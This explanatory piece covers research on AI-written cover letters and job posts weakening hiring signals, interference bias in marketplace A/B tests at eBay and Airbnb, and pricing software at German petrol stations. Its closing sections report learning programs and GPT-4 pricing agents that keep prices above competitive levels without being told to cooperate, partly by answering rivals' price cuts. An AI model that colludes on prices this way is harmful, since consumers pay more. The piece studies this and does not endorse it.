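Suppose a letter written for a specific job is worth $3 to a worker because it improves their chances of being hired. An able worker understands the job post at once and spends $1 worth of time on the letter, while a less able worker would have to spend $5, so only the able worker writes one. An employer can then treat such a letter as a sign of ability even if it contains no useful facts. If a tool cuts the cost to a few cents for both workers, both send a letter and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

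With partial use, the employer has to guess who had help. Cui and colleagues model this by treating the quality of a letter, h, as the worker's ability plus luck, plus a fixed amount A if the worker used the tool. In the version they simulate, average ability is zero, ability and luck vary equally, and A is 1. The employer's best estimate of a worker's ability is then

½ × (h − A × g(h)),

where g(h) is the probability that a letter of quality h was written with the tool.

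Suppose a worker writes a letter of quality 1 without help. Before the tool exists, the employer estimates her ability at 0.50. Once half of all workers use the tool, a letter of that quality has a 56% chance of having been written with it, so the employer's estimate falls to 0.22 if she still writes her own. If she uses the tool, the quality of her letter rises to 2 and the estimate to 0.66. The direct effect of using the tool is therefore 0.44, but 0.28 of that comes from avoiding the drop from 0.50 to 0.22. Compared with a world without the tool, she gains only 0.16.

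This spillover differs from the one in France, where untreated graduates lost jobs because their rivals searched better. On the freelancing platform, a worker can lose an employer's confidence even if no rivals for the job used the tool, because the employer doesn't know that none of them did.

### What employers paid for a customised letter

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates the effect of losing this signal. It uses data on 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024, including almost two years before the release of ChatGPT.

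Because a worker can copy phrases from the job post without understanding it, Galdin and Silbert used a language model instead of counting shared words. The model scored each letter 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions, which count double, concern customisation, such as whether the worker has clearly read the post and understands the goal of the task. A letter scores zero on these five if it is nearly identical to another letter by the same worker. The other four concern general quality, such as grammar and relevant experience.

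Each worker also names a price for the job, $149 on average, so the researchers could compare the effects of a better letter and a lower price. Before language models, raising the letter's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting hired as much as asking for $26 less. By the spring of 2024, it helped only as much as asking for $15 less.

The letters seem to have worked as signals of effort. Workers spent an average of a minute and a half between opening a job post and applying. The same worker's letters scored higher when the worker took longer, and hired workers who had taken longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. But for letters drafted with the platform's tool, more time was associated with a lower score. After language models spread, a high score no longer predicted that a job would end with a five-star rating.

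This is compatible with the résumé trial, in which writing help did not harm employers. Galdin and Silbert found that employers paid for customisation but not, to any measurable degree, for general writing quality. Software that corrects the spelling in a profile does not affect the evidence of a worker's interest in a particular job, because the worker uses the same profile for every job.

### A simulated market without letters

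We can't tell who gets the jobs instead just from knowing that employers pay less for good letters. The data don't record workers' ability, and language models changed much else at the same time. For instance, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a *structural model*, a set of equations for how people make decisions, with unknown quantities estimated from data. Researchers can then change one feature of the market and solve the equations again to predict what everyone would do.

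In this model, the employer can't see each worker's ability or cost of doing the job. Each worker chooses a price and how much effort to put into the letter. For a worker of ability a, effort e costs e²/(2 × exp(a)), so the same effort costs a more able worker less, as in Spence's argument. The estimation has three steps.

1. The data from before language models show how a worker's chance of getting hired depended on price and effort.
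2. Given those chances, the workers' choices reveal the hidden quantities. If two workers stood to gain equally from another minute of writing and only one of them spent it, writing must have cost her less, so the model gives her a higher ability. Prices reveal the cost of doing the job in a similar way.
3. The employers' choices then show how much they value the ability that a letter leads them to expect.

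Employers valued one standard deviation more ability at $52. They could learn little about ability elsewhere, since visible characteristics such as reputation and country explained only about 3% of the differences between workers. More able workers also tended to have slightly higher costs, so they had a disadvantage in competing on price.

Galdin and Silbert then removed the letters from the simulated market, so that workers choose only a price and employers judge them by price and visible characteristics. The table compares the results with the changes the researchers recorded on the platform after ChatGPT's release.

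| Outcome | Simulated change without letters | Recorded change on the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring rate of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% | unknown |
| Hiring rate of the least able fifth | +14% | unknown |
| Average price of the winning worker | −5% | −5% |
| Share of jobs that led to a hire | −1.5% | −3% |
| Total surplus (the combined gain of workers and employers) | −1% | unknown |

The loss falls on workers, whose surplus drops by 4% even though they no longer spend time writing letters. Employers gain slightly because they pay less, which makes up for hiring less able workers. The most able workers with the highest costs fare worst, with 24% fewer hires.

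These outcomes are simulated, and nobody has observed able freelancers losing a fifth of their work. The matching fall in asking prices, about 4% across all applications, is only weak confirmation because it may have had other causes. The share of hires that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, which fits less well, since that share might be expected to rise if employers were choosing more by price. However, the doubling of applications per job could explain the drop.

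The size of the simulated effects depends on two assumptions. The first is that the traits that let a worker write a customised letter quickly are also the ones employers want. The five-star ratings support this, but only for workers who got hired. The second is that letters become worthless and nothing replaces them. In 2024 employers were still paying $15 for a better letter, so letters had lost only part of their value, and employers might find another test, such as a short paid trial.

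The simulation is compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding on total hiring. In the simulation, the share of jobs with a hire falls from 40.9% to 40.2%, a change too small to notice in a graph of the platform before and after the launch. An evaluator who tracked only the number of hires could miss a large shift in hiring from able to less able workers.

A structural model can estimate a global effect without an untreated market. That is useful here because by 2024 any freelancer could use a chatbot, so no untreated market existed. In France, researchers had areas without counselling to compare against because counselling was assigned at random. Galdin and Silbert have to calculate the comparison from their model, so their estimate depends on how well the model describes the behaviour of workers and employers.

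### Job posts written by AI

Employers also send a signal when they write a detailed job post, because the time it takes suggests that they intend to hire. In an experiment in mid-2023, an online labour market offered AI-written first drafts to half of the new employers who were thinking of posting a job. Wiles and Horton (2025), in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, report that these employers were 19% more likely than the other half to post a job and spent 44% less time writing the post, but the number of matches between workers and employers did not increase.

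The extra posts came from employers who were less set on hiring, and the AI drafts were more generic. In an MIT Sloan article about the experiment, Wiles explains that with AI, the effort in a post no longer showed how serious the employer was. An earlier draft of the study, *More, but Worse* (2024), reports that employers with AI help were 20% more likely to post a job, but their posts were 18% less likely to lead to a hire. Together, these effects mean about as many hires with AI help as without it (1.20 × 0.82 ≈ 0.98).

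Job seekers lost time as a result. The earlier draft reports that posts with AI help each attracted 5% more applications, many of them to employers who would never hire anyone. Wiles and Horton estimate that the loss to job seekers was six times the value of the time that employers saved. A trial that measured only employers would have missed this loss, because it fell on people who were in neither the treatment group nor the control group. People who review bug reports and grant proposals face a similar problem when writing takes less effort.

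### A trial at 1%, 50% and 100% use

Suppose Freelancer.com had given its tool to workers at random. For the same worker as before, whose own letter has a quality of 1, the table shows the employer's estimate of her ability at different levels of tool use.

| Share of workers using the tool | Estimate if she uses it | Estimate if she doesn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.50 | – |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
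| 50% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.50 | – | – |

When 1% of letters are written with AI help, employers have little reason to suspect any letter, so the trial would show a large benefit and the control group would be almost unaffected. At 50%, the trial would show a benefit nearly as large, 0.44, but 0.28 of it would come from the control group's loss. At 100%, employers know that every letter had help and discount them all by the same amount, so the worker is no better off than before anyone had help.

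This model assumes that the tool improves every letter equally, so letters are also as informative when every applicant uses it as when none did. The evidence is against that assumption. Cui and colleagues found that the best writers improved about half as much as the weakest. This makes letters more alike, and employers cannot undo that by discounting every letter equally. If employers instead ignore letters, as in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the gap between users and non-users disappears. A trial in which half of applicants use the tool might then show no effect, even though able workers in both groups have lost their means of standing out.

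In a Dutch experiment reported in *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues had 137 students write cover letters to one of four large companies. This was in the spring of 2024, when many job seekers already used language models. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters who did not know who had used it rated this group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, but were no more likely to want to interview the writers. The researchers' explanation is that ChatGPT improved the standard passages but not the account of the applicant's motivation, which recruiters care about more. With so few students, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit to their chances of an interview. The researchers then put their findings into a model of the whole labour market, and still estimated an efficiency loss of up to 0.8% compared with a market in which no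 job seeker uses such tools.

Freelancer.com could have measured more of the global effect by withholding the tool from randomly chosen job categories. It would have needed to record who got hired and how well they did the work, since the number of hires would probably have been about the same with or without the tool. It would also have needed to start before GPT-4 came out, because after that workers in every category could get a similar letter elsewhere.

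## Experiments on online marketplaces

There are several ways to test a tool whose users compete with one another. One is to withhold it from whole job categories, as Freelancer.com might have done. Online marketplaces have developed most of these methods, because they run experiments constantly and can lose money when the results are misleading.

Online marketplaces usually experiment with *A/B tests*. Wang's *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace* describes how eBay runs them. The site picks visitors at random by their account or browser cookie and shows them a new feature, while other visitors see the existing site. Interference distorts these tests as it does trials of job-search help. For example, if a ride-hailing company gives some riders a discount, those riders take more of the cars and everyone else waits longer, so the discount looks more effective than it is.

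### A tool that only moves bookings

Suppose a holiday-rental site operates in 20 towns. Each town has 100 hosts and 1,000 guests a week, and each guest books one stay, so a host averages 10 bookings a week. The site develops an AI agent that rewrites listings and answers questions. Guests are 1.5 times as likely to choose a host who uses the agent, but they would all have booked somewhere without it.

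The site gives the agent to a random half of the hosts in each town. The 50 hosts with the agent have a weight of 1.5 each and the other 50 have a weight of 1, for a total of 125. A host with the agent therefore gets 1,000 × 1.5/125 = 12 bookings a week, and a host without it gets 8. The test shows a 50% advantage, but each town still has 1,000 bookings. When the site releases the agent to everyone, all hosts go back to 10 bookings a week, and a site that earns a commission on each booking earns no more than it did before.

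### Measured errors at eBay and Airbnb

Thomas Blake and Dominic Coey first reported this error on a real marketplace in 2014, when they reanalysed a test in which eBay sent marketing emails to some of its users. Goli and colleagues explain that recipients won more auctions because of the emails, so the control group lost more often. Comparing the two groups overstated the effect of the emails by a factor of two, as would happen if the control group lost about as much as the recipients gained.

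eBay had not set up its test to measure interference, so Blake and Coey had to work out the error afterwards. A more direct method is to run the same test with two kinds of random assignment and compare the results. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, report such an experiment on Airbnb. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb charged guests a higher fee than usual on some listings and a lower fee than usual on others.

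The researchers sorted listings into clusters of up to 1,000, using records of which listings guests viewed in the same search session. In a random quarter of the clusters, they assigned the higher or lower fee to each listing separately, as in an ordinary A/B test. In the other three quarters, they gave every listing in a cluster the same assignment.

| | Individual assignment | Cluster assignment |
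|---|---|---|
| Listings | 647,377 | 1,955,405 |
| Effect of the higher fee on bookings per listing | −0.345 | −0.277 |
| Standard error | 0.013 | 0.012 |

Only the relative sizes of these effects are meaningful, because the researchers multiplied all the booking figures by an undisclosed constant. The ordinary test overstated how much the higher fee reduced bookings by 0.068, which is 19.76% of its estimate, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This probably happened because guests who saw both fees in one search could switch to a cheaper listing, which lowered bookings in the higher-fee group and raised them in the other.

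The true error is probably larger, because some guests compare listings from different clusters. An earlier version of the study, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020), estimated the error at 32.60%, but the published figure replaces that estimate.

The estimated error was 29% in places with few searches per available night and 12% in places with many. This fits the French finding that displacement was worst where jobs were scarce, but the difference between the two Airbnb figures is not statistically significant.

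The interference probably did not come from hosts copying each other. In the month before the experiment, only 21.3% of hosts looked at a competing listing in their area. Software that sets prices could check every nearby competitor each day, so in a test of pricing agents, interference might come from sellers as well as guests.

The 2020 version also describes a test closer to one of an AI agent, in which Airbnb changed the algorithm that suggests prices to hosts. The ordinary test found a statistically significant loss of 0.106 bookings per listing, while the clustered test found a smaller loss that was not significant. Going by the point estimates, interference accounted for 54% of the ordinary result, but the difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Hosts could ignore the suggestions, which diluted the effect and made any error in the estimate harder to detect.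 A test of an AI agent that many people decline to use would have the same difficulty.

### Price tests that point the wrong way

An error of 20% may not change a company's decision, but interference can also reverse the apparent effect on profit. Suppose a platform with negligible costs raises the price of half its listings by 10%. If it raised every price, it would lose 5% of its bookings and its revenue would rise by 4.5% (1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045). During the test, however, the higher-priced listings lose another 8% of their original bookings to the cheaper ones. Revenue falls by about 4% on the higher-priced listings (1.10 × 0.87 = 0.957) and rises by 8% on the others. The price rise therefore appears to reduce profit, although applying it to every listing would increase profit.

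*Price Experimentation and Interference* (Johari, Page and Weintraub, 2023) works out when a price test can give the wrong sign for the effect on profit. Using published estimates for Airbnb in large American cities, the paper calculates that a test on listings could give the wrong sign in every city. This is a result from a model, not a record of mistakes Airbnb made. In the model, a test may lead a platform to reject a profitable price rise, but not to approve an unprofitable one. The paper also derives a correction for small price changes, which requires an equal split between the two prices.

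### Assigning whole clusters

The designs that follow replace the assumption of no interference with a weaker one about where interference occurs. Imbens, Masoero and colleagues (2023) warn in *Experimental Design in Marketplaces* that such assumptions are untestable, even in a randomised experiment.

In the rental example, the site could give the agent to every host in ten randomly chosen towns and to nobody in the other ten. Hosts would average 10 bookings in both groups, and the site would correctly conclude that the agent adds no bookings overall.

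This works if each guest considers only one town. Suppose instead that a fifth of guests compare a town that has the agent with one that doesn't. These guests provide 2 of the average host's 10 bookings, but hosts with the agent get 2.4 from them and the others get 1.6. In total, hosts with the agent get 10.4 bookings and the others get 9.6. The false gap is 0.8 bookings per host, compared with 4 in the ordinary test.

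Holtz and colleagues prove that clustering never makes this kind of error worse, even when the clusters are badly drawn. They assume that treating one seller affects all the others in the same direction, so the proof doesn't cover the many pricing agents that raise some sellers' prices and lower others'.

The cost of clustering is precision, because hosts in the same town have good and bad weeks together, like job seekers in one French employment area. With equal clusters, the variance of the estimate is larger than under individual assignment by a factor of

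1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of hosts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two hosts in the same cluster. With 100 hosts per town and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The site's 2,000 hosts then provide as much information as 336 independent ones, and its margin of error is 2.4 times as wide.

The site needs more towns to get a more precise answer, because adding hosts to the same towns hardly helps. With 1,000 hosts per town, the factor is 50.95, so 20,000 hosts give as much information as 393 independent ones. The limit for 20 towns at this correlation is 20/0.05 = 400, however many hosts they contain.

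Airbnb's results show that even a small correlation between listings within clusters can substantially increase variance. The clustered test had three times as many listings as the individual one but almost the same standard error. With independent listings, its standard error would have been about 0.0075 instead of 0.012, so clustering multiplied the variance by roughly 2.6. The average cluster had 328 listings, which implies a correlation of only about 0.005. Smaller clusters would have increased the variance less but separated more competing listings.

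### Switching a whole market on and off

A *switchback* experiment assigns periods of time, instead of people, to treatment or control. The rental site would turn the agent on for every host in randomly chosen weeks and off for every host in the other weeks. Hosts with the agent would never compete with hosts without it, and the site could run the test even if all its hosts were in one town.

The design assumes that one period doesn't affect the next. This is plausible for taxi rides, which are usually over within an hour, but Holtz and colleagues note that Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book. Suppose a different agent raises a site's bookings from 1,000 to 1,100 a day, and 30% of bookings come from searches the day before. If a coin toss decides each day's setting, the previous day had the agent half the time, so those bookings reflect an average of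 the two settings. Days with the agent then average 0.7 × 1,100 + 0.3 × 1,050 = 1,085 bookings, and days without it average 1,015. The measured effect is 70 bookings instead of 100.

Longer periods reduce this carryover but leave fewer periods to compare. Demand also changes over time for unrelated reasons, as when people buy umbrellas in rainy weeks. Two practical objections are that users see the service change repeatedly and that the company has to expose an entire market to an untested product.

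Agents that learn add to the carryover. An agent that has spent a week bargaining with buyers still has that experience when the operator switches it back on, unless the operator restores an earlier copy. Sellers may not return to their old prices during the weeks without agents.

### Randomising both sides of the market

*Two-sided randomisation* assigns both buyers and sellers, and applies the treatment only when both sides of a pair are in the treatment group. The rental site could give the agent to half the hosts and show its rewritten listings to only half the guests. The other guests would see every host's old listing and get ordinary replies. This would produce the following weekly bookings per host:

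| | From guests who see the agent's work | From other guests |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts with the agent | 6 | 5 |
| Hosts without the agent | 4 | 5 |

The last column provides the baseline that an ordinary test lacks. Guests who don't see the agent's work book 5 stays with hosts who have the agent and 5 with hosts who don't. Guests who do see it book 6 stays with hosts who have the agent and 4 with hosts who don't. The site can therefore measure the displacement directly and see that both groups of guests book 10 stays in total.

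The baseline is accurate only if there are enough rooms. In a busy week, guests who like the rewritten listings might take rooms that the other guests would have booked, so the treatment would affect both columns. Researchers can combine the four cells to adjust for competition on each side. Columbia Business School reports that in simulations this gave less biased estimates than standard tests across a wide range of market conditions. Holtz and colleagues say the design loses little precision.

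The main limitation of randomizing over buyer-seller pairs is that many tools can't treat one pair differently from another. A site can show two versions of a listing to different guests, but a new pricing tool applies to a seller's dealings with all of them. To test a pricing agent this way, a platform would have to show different guests different prices for the same room.

### Splitting budgets

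Advertising platforms have another source of competition, because each advertiser has a limited budget. Suppose a site's advertisers have a total of $1,000 a day to spend, and a new bidding agent buys adverts twice as fast as the old one. If the site uses the new agent for half its users, $667 goes on adverts shown to those users and $333 on the rest. The agent appears to double revenue, but the advertisers would have spent the $1,000 anyway.

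In a *budget-split* experiment, which Liu, Mao and Kang proposed in 2021, the platform randomly divides its users into two halves and gives each half its own share of every advertiser's budget. Here each half has $500 a day, and the agent can't spend the other half's money. The advertiser spends the full $500 in each half, so the test correctly shows no gain in revenue.

The two halves work as separate small markets, so the platform avoids most of the loss of precision that comes from clustering by geography. But the design works only if a market with half the users and half the money behaves like the full one, which may not be true for an advertiser whose budget pays for only a few adverts a day. The design also removes only the competition for budgets. Users in different halves may still compete for the same product, and the two versions of the software may still learn from the same data.

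### Algorithms that train on each other's data

Learning from shared data can distort a test even when users don't compete for anything. Recommendation systems learn from what people click on, and companies usually train both versions in an A/B test on the combined click records. Each version's performance therefore depends partly on data that the other produced. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

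Researchers found signs of spillover between test groups in a large recommendation system. The company had assigned whole countries to either its existing algorithm or one that promoted recently published content. In countries that kept the existing algorithm, people also engaged more with new content, especially where their tastes overlapped with those of the treated countries. The shared system had apparently learned from clicks in the treated countries which new content was good. The researchers do not regard this before-and-after comparison as fully rigorous.

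Shared data can even make the worse algorithm win an A/B test. Suppose a shop can recommend one of two products, and 10% of visitors click on the first when shown it, but only 5% click on the second. An exploring algorithm shows the better product 90% of the time and keeps testing the other, so 9.5% of its visitors click. A greedy algorithm always shows whichever product has done better so far. If it settles on the wrong product half the time when used alone, it averages 7.5%. But in an A/B test with shared data, it learns from the exploring algorithm's data which product is better, and gets 10%. It wins the test by half a percentage point, although using it for everyone would give a click rate two points lower than using the exploring algorithm for everyone.

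Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. They measure regret, the reward an algorithm loses by not always making the best choice. When the greedy algorithm runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. When it shares data with a suitable exploring algorithm, its regret stays below a fixed limit, while the exploring algorithm still loses reward by experimenting. The greedy algorithm therefore looks better in the test even though it is worse alone. The test also understates the size of the mistake, because the measured difference in regret grows only with log T, while the true difference grows with T. If the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, the test still ranks the two correctly.

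Companies usually release software to a growing share of users, and Li and colleagues suggest a check that fits this practice. If overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more users, the ranking is probably backwards. In the shop example, the fall might come late, because even a few visitors assigned to the explorer could supply enough data to keep the greedy algorithm on the right product.

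One remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data. In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, this reduced the bias, as did clustering users and a third design that also divided the items between the two versions. However, an algorithm trained on less data usually performs worse, and the effect may be larger for one version than the other, especially if its group is small. Clustering reduced the bias least in the main comparison, but it did not leave either version short of data.

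*BAFF* (2026) proposes a compromise between sharing and separating the data in advertising auctions, where the problem is worse because only the winning bid leaves a record. Its filters account for how much the two models disagree about which advert to show and what to bid.

Even with separate data, the existing system would keep some advantages. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that a small test takes place in a market that the old algorithm still dominates. Sellers, for example, may continue to write their listings to suit it. This usually favours the old algorithm, so a small test can make a new one look worse than it would be after a full launch. Competition for bookings tends to produce the opposite error, and a test of a new shopping or selling agent could be subject to both.

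### Rivals that experiment at the same time

A company's test result can also depend on tests its rivals are running. Waisman, Sahni and colleagues (2019), in *Parallel Experimentation and Competitive Interference on Online Advertising Platforms*, studied 16 advertising campaigns involving about 22 million users on JD.com, a large Chinese shopping site, over three days in September 2018. For each campaign, the site separately assigned 70% of users to a group that could see the campaign's advert and 30% to a group that could not.

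Because the assignments were independent, the researchers could measure each advert's effect with and without a rival's advert. This is a *factorial design*. In one campaign, the advert added 0.094 visits per user to the product's page when its main rival's advert was off, but only 0.022 when it was on. The ordinary comparison gave 0.044, which is close to the average of the two weighted by the share of users in each of the rival's groups:

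0.7 × 0.022 + 0.3 × 0.094 ≈ 0.044.

The company measured that effect while its rival was advertising to 70% of users. The true effect is half as large as measured if the rival then advertises to everyone, and twice as large as measured if the rival stops advertising.

This campaign had one of the smaller samples, about 24,000 users, and the difference of 0.072 between the two effects has a standard error of 0.030. Across the 16 campaigns, six of these differences were significant at the 10% level, and a joint test rejected the hypothesis that all were zero (p = 0.02). Some rivals' adverts made a campaign more effective instead of less.

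Rivals influenced the experiment in two ways. They sometimes took the space where the company's advert would have appeared, but this changed the number of times people were shown an advert by about 1% at most. They also changed what the company's control group saw. When the site withholds one company's advert, it shows the next one in the queue, which may be a rival's. The company is then comparing its advert with the rival's rather than with no advertising.

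Only the platform can run the factorial design, since no advertiser knows which users are in its competitors' groups. Each rival may or may not advertise, so with 15 rivals a campaign has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible effects, and estimating them required a method that pools similar combinations. In a simulated decision based on one campaign, a company that ignored its rivals could lose more than 30% of its potential extra profit by not advertising when it should have.

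Companies that test selling agents on the same marketplace would face this problem too. Rival agents would be approaching some of the customers in each company's control group, so the measured benefit would depend on how many rivals were running tests that week.

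## Pricing software at German petrol stations and among AI sellers

In most of the marketplace tests, one seller's gain was partly another seller's loss, so a small test showed too large an effect. With pricing software, a small test can show too small an effect. If two neighbouring petrol stations both use the software, each may stop undercutting the other, so both earn more at drivers' expense. A station that uses it alone may gain nothing, because its rival still undercuts it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in Germany, where machine-learning pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017.

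### Finding the stations that used the software

Stations don't announce what software they use, so the researchers inferred it from the stations' prices. Since 2013, German stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government office, which passes the prices on to apps and websites for drivers.

The companies that sell the software advertise that it reacts quickly and continuously to the market, so a station that starts using it should begin to price differently. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), list four signs of this change in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*: how often a station changes its price in a day, how fast it responds to a competitor's change, how strongly its prices react to the cost of crude oil, and how strongly they react to local weather. For each sign, the researchers tested every week to see whether the station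 behaved differently before and after it. The week with the sharpest difference is the best candidate for a *structural break*.

At every station, each sign has a week when it changes most sharply, if only by chance. The researchers therefore counted a station as an adopter only if these breaks fell within four weeks of each other for at least two signs. About 20% of stations met this test. Most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017, as the software was coming onto the market.

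Interference could distort even this step, because a station without the software might start changing its prices faster when its rival does. Assad and colleagues argue in their September 2020 working paper that this was not a serious problem, because in many two-station markets only one station showed the breaks.

### Brand headquarters as an instrument

Comparing the margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) of adopters and non-adopters could still mislead, because stations chose whether to adopt. An unusually capable manager might buy the software and also raise the station's margin in other ways. Economists often deal with this by using an *instrumental variable* (or instrument), which changes who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The offers of counselling in France were an instrument for enrolling because they were made at random.

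Most German stations belong to a brand such as Aral or Shell, whose headquarters can encourage them to adopt pricing software by training staff or paying part of the cost. Assad and colleagues used headquarters' decision as their instrument for adoption. Headquarters decides for many stations at once, so its decision is unlikely to reflect the manager or local conditions of any one station. Because headquarters don't announce these decisions, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

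Suppose 60% of brand A's stations adopt the software but only 10% of brand B's do, and margins then rise by 0.5 cents per litre more at A's stations than at B's. If the software explains the whole difference, adoption raised a station's margin by 0.5 cents divided by the gap in adoption rates (0.5), or 1 cent per litre.

This fails if the brand's decision affects margins in another way. If brand A had also launched a loyalty card in the summer of 2017, the calculation would attribute the card's effect to the software. As a check, the researchers used local broadband quality as another instrument, because the software needs a constant connection. The resulting estimates pointed in the same direction but were about five times as large in the September 2020 version and "somewhat larger" in the January 2021 working paper. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

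### Margins rose only where every station adopted

Adopting pricing software raised a station's margin by about 15% on average, according to Clark and Ershov, but stations with no competitor nearby gained nothing. The gain therefore seems to come from weaker competition, since better demand forecasting would have raised margins at those stations too.

Markets with two or three stations provide more direct evidence. Margins did not change where only some of the stations adopted pricing software, but they rose by almost 40% where all of them did, compared with markets where none did.

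The estimated rise in margins has varied between versions. For markets with two stations, the working papers gave 28% in September 2020 and 38% in January 2021. A notice for a talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gives 30% for markets with two or three stations. In the January 2021 version, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre from about 8 cents, and pump prices rose by 4 cents per litre, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

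A study of lone adopters would have found that the software had no effect on margins. In a similar study, *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg examined Swedish petrol stations between 2021 and 2023, when only a handful used AI, and found that margins were on average somewhat lower with AI. The Swedish Competition Authority (2024) nevertheless warned that competition could weaken if the technology spread.

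### How programs can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose two stations each choose a high or a low price every day. The table shows one station's daily profit.

| | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | €1,000 | €300 |
| Own price is low | €1,500 | €600 |

On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Both stations therefore charge the low price and earn €600 each, although each would earn €1,000 if both charged the high price.

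This changes if each station expects the other to react. Suppose the rival answers a cut by charging the low price for the next four days. Undercutting then earns 1,500 + 4 × 600 = €3,900 over five days, while keeping the price high earns €5,000. Both stations can therefore keep their prices high without making an agreement or sending each other messages.

A program can discover this by trial and error. In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used a method called *Q-learning*, which keeps a table with an estimated value for each price in each situation, such as the prices both firms charged last time. After every round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just tried:

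new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation).

Here λ sets how fast the program learns and δ sets how much weight it gives future profits. Suppose that after the program cuts its price, the rival tends to charge a low price too. The best value in that situation is low, so the estimate for the price cut falls, even if the cut was profitable on the day.

After long training, the programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to cooperate. If one program cut its price, the other responded with lower prices for several rounds and then gradually raised them.

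German stations behaved similarly. Where all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after a rival did, but no more likely to follow a price rise. A station whose rival responds within minutes never gets the day in which it would make €1,500, so fast matching makes undercutting even less attractive.

### Collusion or incomplete learning

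Some economists doubt that high prices show that programs have learned to punish each other. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai proposed that correlated mistakes may instead keep the programs from discovering that undercutting is profitable. Suppose both stations' programs happen to test high prices on the same days and low prices on the same days. Each program records €1,000 on high-price days and €600 on low-price days, but never the €1,500 it could earn by undercutting. Both then settle on the high price, although neither would punish a rival for cutting it.

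*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which two sellers offer the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. The researchers paired each of seven standard learning methods with the others and with a copy of itself, for ten million rounds. One method, UCB, learns only from the profits its own prices have earned, so it has no rule for punishing a rival that undercuts it. Two copies of UCB still ended up near the highest price allowed.

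Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 reached competitive prices, but many took a long time. When neither program used the rival's prices to work out what it could have earned, reaching competitive prices took a median of 600,000 rounds. A station that changed its price every hour would take 68 years to complete that many rounds, so high prices caused by incomplete learning could last longer than the station stays in business.

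Drivers pay the same whether prices are high because the software makes mistakes or because it punishes undercutting, but the remedies differ. A station with better software could end its rivals' mistakes by undercutting them, but the prospect of punishment would deter it from trying. Legal action is also difficult because competition authorities mostly look for communication between firms, and Clark and Ershov note that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries.

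Assad and colleagues used timing to tell the two explanations apart. If the programs were bad at competing, margins should have risen as soon as all the stations in a market adopted them. Margins started to rise only about a year later. This suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut rivals, but managers may also have taken a year to trust the software with their prices.

*Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) offers a third explanation. In its model, one firm adopting better pricing technology can be enough to raise every firm's prices, without punishment or mistakes. This doesn't fit the small German markets, where one adopter made no difference.

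### Language models as sellers

Q-learning needs long and costly training, and competitors can exploit a firm that uses it, whereas a language model can start setting prices immediately from a written instruction. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether agents built on language models also keep prices high.

Two agents running on GPT-4 each set the price for one firm over 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent saw the notes it had written for itself, along with both firms' prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 earlier rounds. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and neither was told that its competitor was a computer. The researchers told each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit and never mentioned cooperation.

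Each product cost $1 to make. In theory, competing firms would charge $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92. In one version of the instructions, the researchers reminded the agents that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. These agents charged an average of $1.69 in the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the two theoretical prices. In the other version, the researchers repeated that the agents should not undermine profitability. Prices were even higher, and the firms' combined profit was close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper might write either version without meaning to affect competition.

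The researchers also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make them care less about future retaliation. The average price was still $1.69.

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war, a danger some of them mentioned in their notes. To test whether such notes affected behaviour, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then charged about 4 cents more. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount.

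The agents also responded weakly to each other's price cuts. With the instructions that stressed profitability, a 10-cent cut by one agent was followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next round. With the reminder about lower prices, the response was about a fifth as large. It is unclear whether such small responses could make undercutting unprofitable, so the dispute over incomplete learning applies to these agents too.

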